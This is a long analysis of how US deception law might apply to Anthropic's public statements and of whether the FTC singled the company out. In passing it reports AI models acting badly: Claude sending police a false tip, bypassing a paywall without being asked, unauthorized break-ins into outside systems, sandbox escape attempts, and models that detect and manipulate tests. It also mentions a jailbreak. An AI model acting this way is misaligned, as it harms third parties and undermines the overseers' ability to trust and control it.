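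A company could avoid the problem by telling customers about the steering, but a line in the terms of service might not be enough. Complying with a state law would not excuse deception. The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law, which it fears will push developers to alter answers so that their customers' decisions don't have discriminatory results. The FTC argues that federal law would override any state law that required deception.

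The draft would not treat hallucinations, the false answers that models give because of technical limits, as deceptive in themselves, but misleading customers about how often they happen could be deceptive. The same reasoning would probably cover many of the 2026 safety incidents. Nobody designed Claude to send the Philadelphia police a false tip, so the tip wasn't deliberate steering. A company would face more legal risk if it told customers that such behavior was rarer than its records showed.

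Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell (2026) opposed the draft in a letter on behalf of about 20 states and the District of Columbia. She argued that no AI output is neutral, because developers choose the training data and then adjust the model, for example to stop it from helping people build weapons. She also warned against a blanket exception for hallucinations, since developers may eventually be able to prevent them and choose not to. That is a good objection, because once a company knows how to fix an error cheaply, "technical limits" no longer explain why the error remains.

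The FTC conceded that users expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against other goals. Most people probably also expect it to refuse to help build a bomb, so an open refusal would not deceive them. A developer would come much closer to what the draft condemns if it secretly made its model give worse answers on certain subjects while the model appeared to do its best, even if the motive was safety.

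Arnold & Porter expects companies to complain that terms such as "accuracy" and "best output" are too vague and that the policy would interfere with free speech. The draft would also carry limited weight in court. The law firm BCLP pointed out that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can give. The 1983 letter has more authority because the FTC based it on decades of decided cases. TechFreedom objected to a statement on AI on the grounds that the agency had no such cases.

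## What Anthropic has told the public about safety, privacy and performance

No public source identifies the statements that the FTC is investigating. The choice of examples below and the judgments about how each would fare under the deception test are therefore outside analysis, not the FTC's.

Anthropic's relevant public statements are of five kinds:

- statements about privacy, including whether it trains models on users' chats
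- promises about its own conduct, chiefly in its Responsible Scaling Policy
- general assurances that it builds safe and reliable AI
- measured results, many of them in system cards, its test reports on each model
- warnings that its models are dangerously capable

The FTC's strongest case would probably be on privacy. Anthropic told users they were "always in control" of whether it trained on their chats, but its privacy policy made exceptions. The FTC's weakest case would probably be on Anthropic's warnings of danger, because the events of 2026 largely confirmed them.

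### Training on users' chats

In June 2024 Anthropic wrote that it did not train its models on users' data "unless a user gives us explicit permission to do so" (quoted in Willison, 2024). It added that it had not trained them on any customer's data so far. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) called this an opt-in approach, and heise online's *Opt-out required* later noted that the practice had set Anthropic apart from its competitors.

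Anthropic changed the practice in August 2025. It announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it would train on chats from Free, Pro and Max users who allowed it, and would keep those chats for five years instead of 30 days. Existing users had until October 8 to decide, after which they had to make a choice to continue using Claude. The changes did not apply to customers on commercial terms, including most businesses.

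Anthropic presented its new policy on training Claude with users' chats as "giving users the choice". But according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), it had previously trained on users' conversations only when they submitted feedback, so the main effect of the change was to let Anthropic ask for much more data. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out consent.

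The pop-up that asked for consent could be a problem for Anthropic. According to techyes, it had a big black "Accept" button for the new terms and, below that in smaller print, a line about training beside a switch that Anthropic had set to "On". Someone in a hurry could easily press the button without realizing that it also permitted training. Anthropic could reply that the choice was on the same screen and that users could reverse it at any time.

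Anthropic's records could help settle that dispute. Suppose the company tested two versions of the pop-up, and 90% of users allowed training when the switch started on but only 40% did when it started off. The gap would suggest that many people had not really made a choice. The FTC could ask for the results of any such tests.

Anthropic's promise of control is easier to challenge. Its announcement described using data to improve Claude and to strengthen its safeguards against scams and other abuse, then told users they were always in control of the setting and of "whether we use your data in this way". A reasonable user would conclude that turning the setting off stopped both uses.

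ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* quotes a clause under which Anthropic will still use some chats "for model improvement" after a user opts out. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* explains one exception to the opt-out. If Anthropic flags a conversation for safety review, it may use it to train models for its Safeguards team, which works to prevent misuse. Yet on the same page, Anthropic tells users that they "maintain full control". The exceptions date back to at least August 2025, when Wheeler noted that Anthropic could still process some content from people who opted out.

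The FTC would have most of what it needs on this claim. The claim is express, and Anthropic knows how it uses the data, so it could not cite scientific uncertainty as a defense. Anthropic's own policy contradicts the claim, so the FTC would not need evidence of a leak or break-in. People also tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, and many would care whether a company used those conversations for training.

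Anthropic would have a reasonable defense. It disclosed the exception, and many users would accept some use of flagged chats to catch criminals. It could also argue that "in this way" referred only to the ordinary training that the switch controls. If Anthropic flags one conversation in 100,000, the FTC might struggle to show that the exception matters to typical customers. But people who discuss drugs, hacking or violence are probably more likely to have their chats flagged, and they may have the most reason to want privacy.

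Anthropic's 2025 terms covered resumed chats as well as new ones. A user could have started a chat in 2024, when Anthropic promised not to train on it without explicit permission, and added one message in late 2025. If Anthropic then trained on the earlier messages, it would be relying on the pop-up as that explicit permission, and the FTC's warning to AI companies about broken privacy promises could apply.

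### Data retention for businesses

Anthropic has also changed its terms for business customers, though more openly. Some companies had agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their prompts or Claude's answers. In Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, it announced that from June 9, 2026 it would require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5. It explained that some attacks become visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. (Thirty days was already familiar from the consumer version, where Anthropic had made it the default in Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*.)

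Customers disliked the new data-retention rule, and this may have reduced Anthropic's sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Fable's data-retention problems among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter. In September, Anthropic announced a system that would automatically monitor use on customers' own clouds (TechRadar, *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*). By November 23, business customers could keep the prompts and responses on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*).

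This episode would help the FTC show that privacy terms affect purchases. But it would be a weak deception case by itself, because Anthropic announced the rule, gave its reasons and, on its own platform, required customers to turn retention on before using the new models. Customers who disliked the terms could keep using an older model.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out how Anthropic intends to manage catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic first published it in September 2023. The company calls the policy a "voluntary framework" on its web page about it, updated on December 2, 2026.

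| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but doubled the time between full evaluations to six months |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added new risk thresholds, but dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that certain security measures had to stop |
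| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and introduced regular Risk Reports |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Clarified Anthropic's freedom to pause, revised some thresholds and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, more say over outside reviews |

The most important change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came with version 3.0. Until then, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not other companies did the same. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends strict standards for the whole industry but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped developing AI while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

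Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances. For example, if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would continue development only with a strong argument that catastrophic risk was under control. This commitment would lapse if Anthropic no longer believed it had a significant lead.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR on the original idea, explained that responsible scaling policies were partly meant to force companies to work urgently on safety. A company that can't train a model until it has certain protections has a strong reason to build them. A promise that depends on competitors' actions puts less pressure on the company.

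Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the revision broke promises that many people had "relied upon when making important decisions". The research organization GovAI was more sympathetic, arguing in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. It also worried that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

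Both reactions are compatible with the law on deception. A customer who read the policy in 2025 could reasonably have believed that Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model whatever its rivals did. Anthropic openly withdrew that assurance in 2026. The withdrawal may have disappointed the customer, but it doesn't show that the assurance was false in 2025. The FTC normally doesn't have to prove intent, but it would struggle to call a promise about the future deceptive without evidence that the company doubted the promise at the time. A 2025 email in which an executive predicted that Anthropic would never pause alone would be very useful to investigators.

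The timing of the change also helps Anthropic. The company says it had not yet faced the situation that worried it, in which it would have to stop while less careful rivals went ahead. If so, it changed the promise before it had to decide whether to keep it.

It is also difficult to show that the policy mattered to customers. Few people paying for help with their emails have read its 21 pages. But there is some evidence that safety practices matter commercially. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers. His claim about customers is modest, but a large business with a long contract might have chosen Claude partly because of the old policy.

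The FTC might find it easier to prove that Anthropic broke one of its smaller promises. Anthropic now commits to sharing complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, having an outside party review its compliance about once a year, and not using non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. Investigators could check each of these from company records. But hardly any customers would have bought Claude because of these promises, which could weaken the FTC's case. The promises most likely to attract customers are broader and harder to prove false.

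Events since the prospectus have given the critics mixed support. On November 19, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had triggered part of the RSP. On November 30, Amodei announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). That suggests Anthropic will accept some commercial cost for safety. But the pause does not cover development, and Amodei wrote in the same essay that stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable.

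### General assurances

Anthropic's *Model training notice* says the company is "building reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems". (People can understand the inner workings of an interpretable system, and a steerable system follows directions.) Elsewhere on its website, Anthropic says only that it is "working to build" such systems. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) refers to the company's commitment to AI safety and responsibility.

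Most people would read these phrases as describing what Anthropic is trying to do. Anthropic can be working on reliability even though Claude often makes mistakes, just as a hospital can be working to save lives even though a patient dies. "Building reliable" systems is a somewhat stronger claim, because it could imply that the present ones are reliable, but it is still vague.

The Georgia incident, in which Claude bypassed a paywall without being asked to, is a fair counterexample to "steerable". But one counterexample doesn't disprove a general description, and Anthropic has published plenty of evidence that its models can misbehave. The FTC would more likely quote phrases like this as background to a complaint about something specific. The same incident would be much more damaging if Anthropic had told a customer that Claude would never bypass an access restriction.

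### Measured results

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gives a precise figure for attempted sandbox escapes, 1.5%. This doesn't show the rate for ordinary work, because the task was impossible without an escape. The figure is also unflattering, so it is unlikely to have been meant as advertising.

Such a figure can still mislead. Models increasingly recognize tests, and a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges in the current RSP that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". If its researchers had good evidence that this made a published score much too low, Anthropic would need to say so beside the score. A company deciding whether to let Claude manage its servers might not see a general warning in another document.

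Anthropic is less precise when it has to judge whether a model has crossed one of its risk thresholds. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic admits on its policy page, as of May 2026, that such decisions require assessments "more subjective than we would like". To compensate, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work.

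That report came out on February 10. In January, an early version of the same model had carried out the break-in that Anthropic did not discover until August. Anthropic therefore assessed the model's behavior without knowing about one of the most relevant examples, which was in its own test records. This doesn't prove the threshold decision wrong, since hacking a website is different from automating research or sabotaging an AI company. If Anthropic told customers that it had thoroughly reviewed those records, the FTC would have a more promising case.

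Some of Anthropic's claims have titles that are more ambitious than its measurements justify. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had completed a goal called "World-class internal red-teaming", which means attacking its own systems to find their weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company had defined success as matching or beating the outsiders it pays to find ways around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic compared an automated system with the outsiders' results from April 20 to September 11.

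The "world-class" claim would probably withstand a challenge, even though a buyer might take it to mean that Anthropic had compared itself with other companies. The phrase is a common boast, and Anthropic explained the actual comparison under the heading. That could change if the company used the phrase in an advertisement without the explanation.

### Warnings about danger

Anthropic often warns about its own products. When it introduced the 30-day retention rule, it described Claude Mythos 5 as "a substantial increase in model capabilities", some of which people could use maliciously. In September 2026 it disclosed that it had blocked accounts whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). It also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity",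 according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

A warning about a model's dangers can also advertise its abilities. If a company says its model is too good at hacking to release without special precautions, a bank's security department may conclude that the model would be excellent at finding security flaws in the bank's software. The FTC could treat an exaggerated warning as a false performance claim, and Anthropic would need evidence for the abilities it described.

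Anthropic has evidence for its claim about Mythos 5's hacking ability, because the model got into a security company's database during a test. That incident substantiated the claim, though it was a terrible way to do so. To make a plausible case, the FTC would need a different warning, one that Anthropic's tests did not support.

The warnings could hurt Anthropic more in an unfairness case, because they show that it knew its models could do serious damage. That makes it harder to excuse leaving test machines connected to the internet.

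### What the critics say

Some critics think Anthropic profits from talking about danger. The State of AI called existential risk "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because it helped set the company apart from competitors. It cited Jacob Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and resigned that September. Coxon considered the safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. His example is therefore better evidence that the reputation attracts people than that Anthropic faked it.

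Others complain that Anthropic says too little about the danger. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the risks and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic could in principle exaggerate the danger when talking to customers and understate it when talking to investors, but the FTC would have to show this for each statement rather than rely on a general feeling that the company uses fear when it is useful.

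A more serious criticism is that Anthropic is less careful than its reputation suggests. The best evidence is how long its models' break-ins went unnoticed. Techkoll reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has condemned Anthropic for what it called a reckless race toward AI that can improve itself. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz judged the company's safety culture to be relatively strong but probably still inadequate.

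That verdict seems about right, and it explains why the criticism is hard to turn into a deception case. Anthropic could be more careful than its competitors and still fall short of what the technology requires, in which case a claim to be unusually careful would be true. To win, the FTC would need a statement that customers cared about and that implied some absolute standard, such as a claim that Anthropic tests its models only in secure environments.

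### Anthropic's record of disclosure

Anthropic's best answer to its critics is that Anthropic itself disclosed much of the evidence against it. Between July and October 2026 it published three reports on its models' unauthorized actions, one of which corrected an earlier explanation that had been too favorable to the models.

Anthropic had admitted smaller failures before. After a year under the RSP, it reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, changed some of the specified test tasks, and left basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities out of some tests. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that these failures posed minimal risk. Its decision to report even a three-day delay suggests that it was not interested only in its image.

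Amodei also defends Anthropic's record by citing decisions that cost it money. He said the company held Mythos back for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control (Constantin, 2026, *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*). Outsiders can't easily calculate how much revenue Anthropic lost.

This record has limits. Anthropic began reviewing the break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the Georgia case became public through a news report. GovAI pointed out that Anthropic's Risk Reports still depend largely on self-reporting, and Mowshowitz recounted that METR had questioned the reports' methods. The law also requires some disclosure. In the RSP, Anthropic refers to separate documents that it uses to comply with laws such as California's SB 53, which regulates developers of advanced AI.

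### Would enforcement discourage disclosure?

If the FTC used Anthropic's own reports to punish it, other developers might investigate less and publish less. A competitor that never searched its records as Anthropic did would have less to disclose, even if its models had behaved worse.

Deception law could strengthen this incentive. A company that publishes 200 pages about its internal tests has many opportunities to make a mistake, whereas keeping quiet about them usually doesn't count as deceiving customers. The company's lawyers could reduce the risk by replacing "we will" with "we aspire to". Anthropic has already moved in that direction, describing the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". It attributes the change to competition and uncertainty about future models, and no public evidence shows that fear of the FTC contributed.

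The usual reply is that the FTC would be punishing a false claim, not the disclosure that exposed it. An airline that advertised that it inspected every engine, then admitted that it had skipped half of them, would not get immunity for the advertisement. If confessing brought immunity, a company could attract customers with a false promise, confess after they had paid and keep the money.

This reply is persuasive against claims made to sell a product and against the privacy promise, which the FTC could challenge without incident reports by comparing the pop-up, the announcement and the policy. It is less persuasive if the FTC searches detailed research reports for sentences that turned out to be wrong. That would give developers a good reason to stop writing such reports, and the public would lose more than it gained.

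Mandatory reporting would solve part of the problem, because a developer couldn't avoid liability by keeping quiet. But the immediate notice that the Super Intelligence Force wants is much less useful than an analysis of why the model misbehaved, and most of that analysis would still be voluntary. The FTC could encourage companies to provide it by treating prompt and thorough disclosure as a reason for a lighter settlement.

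### Policy advocacy and the First Amendment

Anthropic also warns about AI's dangers in order to influence legislation. In the November essay, Amodei proposed a law with five elements, including outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. A draft bill from Anthropic had leaked a month earlier. Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Mowshowitz objected that the draft would have overridden much state law.

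The First Amendment protects this kind of speech much more strongly than advertising, and doesn't protect misleading advertising at all. The FTC can't treat a bad argument for a bill as a deceptive sales claim, even if Anthropic would benefit from the bill or its predictions are wrong. Punishing Amodei for saying that AI might cause a catastrophe would also be legally risky, even if the remark made Claude sound impressive.

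But companies can't turn an advertisement into protected advocacy just by mentioning a public issue. In *Bolger v. Youngs* (1983), the Supreme Court treated a condom maker's pamphlets about sexual health as commercial speech. The justices relied on a combination of three facts: the pamphlets were advertisements, they referred to products, and the company had an economic motive for sending them. A page urging businesses to buy Claude because Anthropic supports strict AI laws would probably be commercial speech too.

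Amodei's essay is mostly advocacy, but it contains factual statements about what Anthropic has done. If the company said it had paused releases but quietly continued them, the FTC could argue that the statement misled customers even though it appeared beside a proposal for legislation. Anthropic would reply that the whole essay deserves full First Amendment protection, and a court might agree. The FTC would have a stronger case if Anthropic repeated the false statement in its sales material.

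The FTC could also use the essay as evidence without punishing anyone for writing it. Amodei's remark that responsible practices sometimes attract customers would help the agency argue that claims about those practices are material. The FTC could then ask an executive under oath which practices and which customers Amodei meant.

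## Whether Anthropic was singled out

Other parts of the Trump administration clearly treated Anthropic worse than its competitors in 2026, and in August a federal district court ruled that some of this treatment was unconstitutional retaliation. There is much less evidence that the FTC singled the company out. The agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day, and both companies had disclosed real break-ins by their models.

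### The warning in the prospectus

Anthropic warned investors in its S-1, the registration statement that includes its prospectus, that its politics could lead to it being "disproportionately or selectively targeted by particular governmental bodies" through investigations, enforcement, licensing restrictions and visa decisions (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*).

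Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that Anthropic also warned of enforcement that competitors in a similar position might not face. The company mentioned "criticism from influential political figures" but did not name Trump. In September, Trump had attacked Amodei in a social media post, calling him, apparently sarcastically, a "perfect little angel". Anthropic added that it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and expected to continue.

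In its warning, Anthropic wrote that its positions had already attracted criticism and "could" lead to disproportionate regulatory action. Curi paraphrased this more strongly, as a prediction that disproportionate scrutiny would likely continue, and thought the administration's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm it.

The warning is weak evidence by itself. Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly because investors may sue over an omission. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) noted that companies routinely warn about changes in policy, and that SpaceX had warned about its relations with US agencies. But SpaceX was worried about losing government business, and Anthropic gets less than 1% of its revenue from government contracts. Anthropic's warning that officials might punish it for its opinions is much less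 routine.

According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), by October 2 Reuters had seen a version of Anthropic's prospectus that warned about the government's attitude toward the company. The FTC sent its first demands 12 days later.

### Scrutiny, selective enforcement and retaliation

People who say that Anthropic was singled out could mean several things, and the law treats them very differently.

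Close scrutiny by an agency is normally legal, and a company whose models broke into other organizations' systems should expect it, whatever its politics.

Selective enforcement means an agency pursues one company and ignores others that did much the same thing. This may be unfair, but it is often legal, because no agency can pursue everyone at once. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could enforce an order against one company before stopping its competitors from doing the same thing, unless the agency had plainly abused its discretion. To win a selective enforcement claim, a company usually has to show that officials chose it for a forbidden reason, such as its religion or its speech.

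Retaliation means acting against a company because of something it said. The First Amendment forbids officials from doing this even if they treat the company's competitors no better. But a retaliation claim normally fails if the officials would have done the same thing anyway.

If FTC staff questioned Anthropic's executives first because Anthropic had published the most detailed incident reports, that would be selective but probably lawful. If they did it because Amodei had campaigned for AI regulation, it would be retaliation, even if they asked the same questions.

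### The Pentagon dispute

Rahman noted that Anthropic was one of four AI companies that won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Anthropic and the Pentagon later fell out over what the military could do with Claude. According to Nolan, Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose because this would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

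In February 2026 Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security, and Anthropic confirmed the designation on March 5. Rahman reported that no other American company had publicly received this label, which the government typically reserves for organizations operating in adversary countries.

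If the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have bought AI from another company. It went further and declared Anthropic a danger to national security. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, which suggests that up to a third still relied on them three months after the designation. Replacing software takes time, but continuing to use the models doesn't fit well with calling the company a threat.

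Anthropic sued, calling the government's actions "unprecedented and unlawful". In August a federal district court largely agreed, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights. But in September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation. By late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

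An appeals court allowed the designation to stand in September, so Anthropic can't easily cite it as an example of retaliation in a claim against the FTC. The judges didn't necessarily endorse the motives behind the designation, since courts usually defer to the government on national security.

In the August ruling, a court found this administration willing to punish Anthropic for its speech, so the suspicion that the FTC singled the company out isn't far-fetched. But the ruling does not prove much about the FTC, because the Pentagon was angry about a contract and used a power that the FTC does not have.

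### The export controls of June 2026

On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, in The Irish Times). Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. The department later lifted the restrictions.

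The department acted after Amazon's researchers reported a possible jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards and make it reveal security flaws in software. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it was not an obvious enemy. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with officials that Friday, but reportedly raised concerns about advanced models in general rather than Anthropic's in particular.

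The restrictions did not cover OpenAI's leading models, although those had shown comparable abilities. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research center at Georgetown University, said it was widely accepted that developers can't fully fix jailbreaks and that the government should expect similar problems in models from OpenAI and Google. People close to the matter said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested and approved Fable days before its release.

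Members of Congress from both parties wanted to know what made Anthropic different. On June 18, four House members asked the Commerce Department what "principled distinctions, if any" it was drawing among advanced models (Duncan 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*). The government had given no official explanation by then.

The administration described the restrictions as a national security measure unrelated to its other disputes with Anthropic. Some evidence supports this. Amazon's report was about Fable, and officials may have had no similar report about an OpenAI model. Officials had also worried for weeks about a South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic had given access to Mythos, and they held off on export controls only after Anthropic withdrew that access. One official said fixing the jailbreak could end the standoff, although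 security experts thought a fix would take weeks and might not prevent new jailbreaks.

A post by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weekend made the official explanation harder to believe. He boasted that his department had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever" and said every passing day proved this had been right. Hegseth does not run the Commerce Department, so his post doesn't establish why that department acted, but he publicly connected two disputes that the administration said were separate.

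The export controls are probably the best evidence that the government has treated Anthropic selectively. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's refusal of the military's terms gave officials a reason, good or bad, to treat it differently. Such a reason is harder to find for the June controls, since OpenAI had similar models on the market at the time.

### How the FTC treated Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC's record looks quite different from the Pentagon's and the Commerce Department's.

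| Federal action | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| FTC study of chatbots and children, September 2025 | Left out | Included |
| Order to stop using a company's technology, February 2026 | Targeted | Not targeted |
| Supply-chain designation, March 2026 | Designated | Not designated |
| Export controls on new models, June 2026 | Two models restricted | Leading models unaffected |
| FTC demands for documents, October 14, 2026 | Received | Received |
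| FTC demands for testimony, October 26, 2026 | Executives received them | Not confirmed by name |

The FTC treated OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic in every action in the table except the last. Curi reported that the two document demands were the same length and asked for the same kinds of material. Officials had described the investigation as industry-wide from the start. They may have said this to look fair, but the agency did send a demand to Anthropic's largest competitor.

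No reports show that Google, Meta or xAI had received document demands by October 26. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their models had carried out attacks outside their test environments, so an agency concerned only with those incidents would probably have started with the same two companies, even in an industry-wide investigation. This explanation would be much weaker if another developer turned out to have had similar break-ins and the FTC ignored them.

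The strongest sign of unequal treatment is that an FTC spokesperson named only Anthropic when confirming the testimony demands. That may be because Curi learned about the Anthropic demands first and asked the agency about those. The spokesperson also said that individuals at other AI companies had received demands, which would be a strange thing to add if the aim was to embarrass Anthropic alone. Even if the FTC didn't single Anthropic out, the headlines still named it.

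The timing also looks suspicious, though there is no evidence that anyone was trying to hurt Anthropic's stock offering. In *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Lansing (2026) described reading the prospectus on the morning of October 26, and Curi's story appeared at about 2 p.m. Washington time. FTC officials could therefore have seen the prospectus, with its complaint about political targeting, before they sent or announced the demands. They could not easily have invented the demands that morning, since they had planned for weeks to take testimony. Someone who wanted to hurt the offering could more easily have chosen the day than started an investigation. But the coincidence is not especially unlikely, because the FTC was sending out demands in the same month that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

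### Who controls the FTC

Congress designed the FTC so that a president could not easily direct it. It has five seats, and one party may hold no more than three. The law let the president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the grounds for removal listed in the FTC Act. According to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*, he wrote that their continued service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities". Melissa Holyoak, a Republican commissioner, later left for another federal job, leaving only Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans.

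Slaughter challenged her removal, but on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limits on removing FTC commissioners were unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Roberts's conclusion that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive". Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice.

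The president can therefore fire Ferguson for refusing to investigate a company, or for investigating one too aggressively. Retaliation is still illegal, because the First Amendment also binds the president, but presidential pressure is more plausible. Anthropic could now explain why Trump's anger at Amodei would affect the FTC by pointing out that Ferguson can lose his job if he displeases Trump. It would have had trouble explaining this before 2025.

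The FTC currently has no Democratic commissioners. A commissioner from the other party could read the agency's confidential files and object publicly if a case looked political. Without one, the public has to judge the investigation from what Ferguson's agency and unnamed officials choose to tell reporters.

At a Senate hearing in April, Senator Andy Kim asked Ferguson whether White House officials had asked him to take up cases, turn them away or decide them in a particular way, and Ferguson said no (Lima-Strong (2026), in *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*). He said he had discussed policy questions with White House advisers, and he declined to comment on any conversations with Trump. The hearing took place before the AI investigation began, so his answer doesn't show whether anyone asked him to investigate Anthropic.

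At the same hearing, Ferguson said that the FTC must not become "the general all-purpose AI regulator". Within six months he was investigating two of the largest AI developers. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's first three disclosures came between the hearing and the announcement, and they would have been a good reason for almost any FTC chair to act, though a critic might see the change as evidence that he had received new instructions.

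### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump gave Ferguson a second job as one of the leaders of his AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Accounts differ on how senior Ferguson is in the group. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Trump unveils AI task force* that he would head it with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) described Clayton as the leader and Ferguson as a member. Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) listed four leaders, including Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

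The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has no budget or authority from Congress. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others, and to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days (by about the start of February 2027).

Ferguson is supposed to work with Anthropic and OpenAI on federal policy while he investigates them. A company might hesitate to disagree with him about policy if he could respond by widening the investigation. It might also tell the Force about an incident to be helpful, and then FTC lawyers might ask about it. Both problems affect OpenAI as much as Anthropic.

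Anthropic has another reason for concern. According to Ruberry, the Force also includes Defense Secretary Hegseth, whose department Anthropic is fighting in court. He and his technology chief now belong to the same small group as Ferguson, the head of the FTC. The FTC's confidentiality rules should keep Anthropic's documents out of the group's meetings, since the Force is not a law-enforcement agency, but they don't prevent Hegseth from telling Ferguson what he thinks of Anthropic.

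The Force can't have prompted the investigation, because the FTC had already confirmed it on September 30, but it could have influenced what came next. The FTC sent both sets of demands after Ferguson joined, and the group's first known instruction to the industry was a response to Anthropic's use of government websites. But OpenAI received its document demand at the same time as Anthropic, which would be surprising if the FTC were acting on Hegseth's grudge.

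### *Media Matters v. FTC*

A recent case shows what retaliation by the FTC might look like. Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors conservative media, published critical reports about advertising on X, Elon Musk's social network. Musk's allies accused it of helping to organize an advertiser boycott.

According to Reason (2026), Ferguson agreed in November 2024, before he became FTC chair, that a boycott could violate competition law. While seeking the job, he promoted his record of "standing up" to "the radical left" and promised to investigate collusion over advertising boycotts. As chair, he hired several outspoken critics of Media Matters as senior staff.

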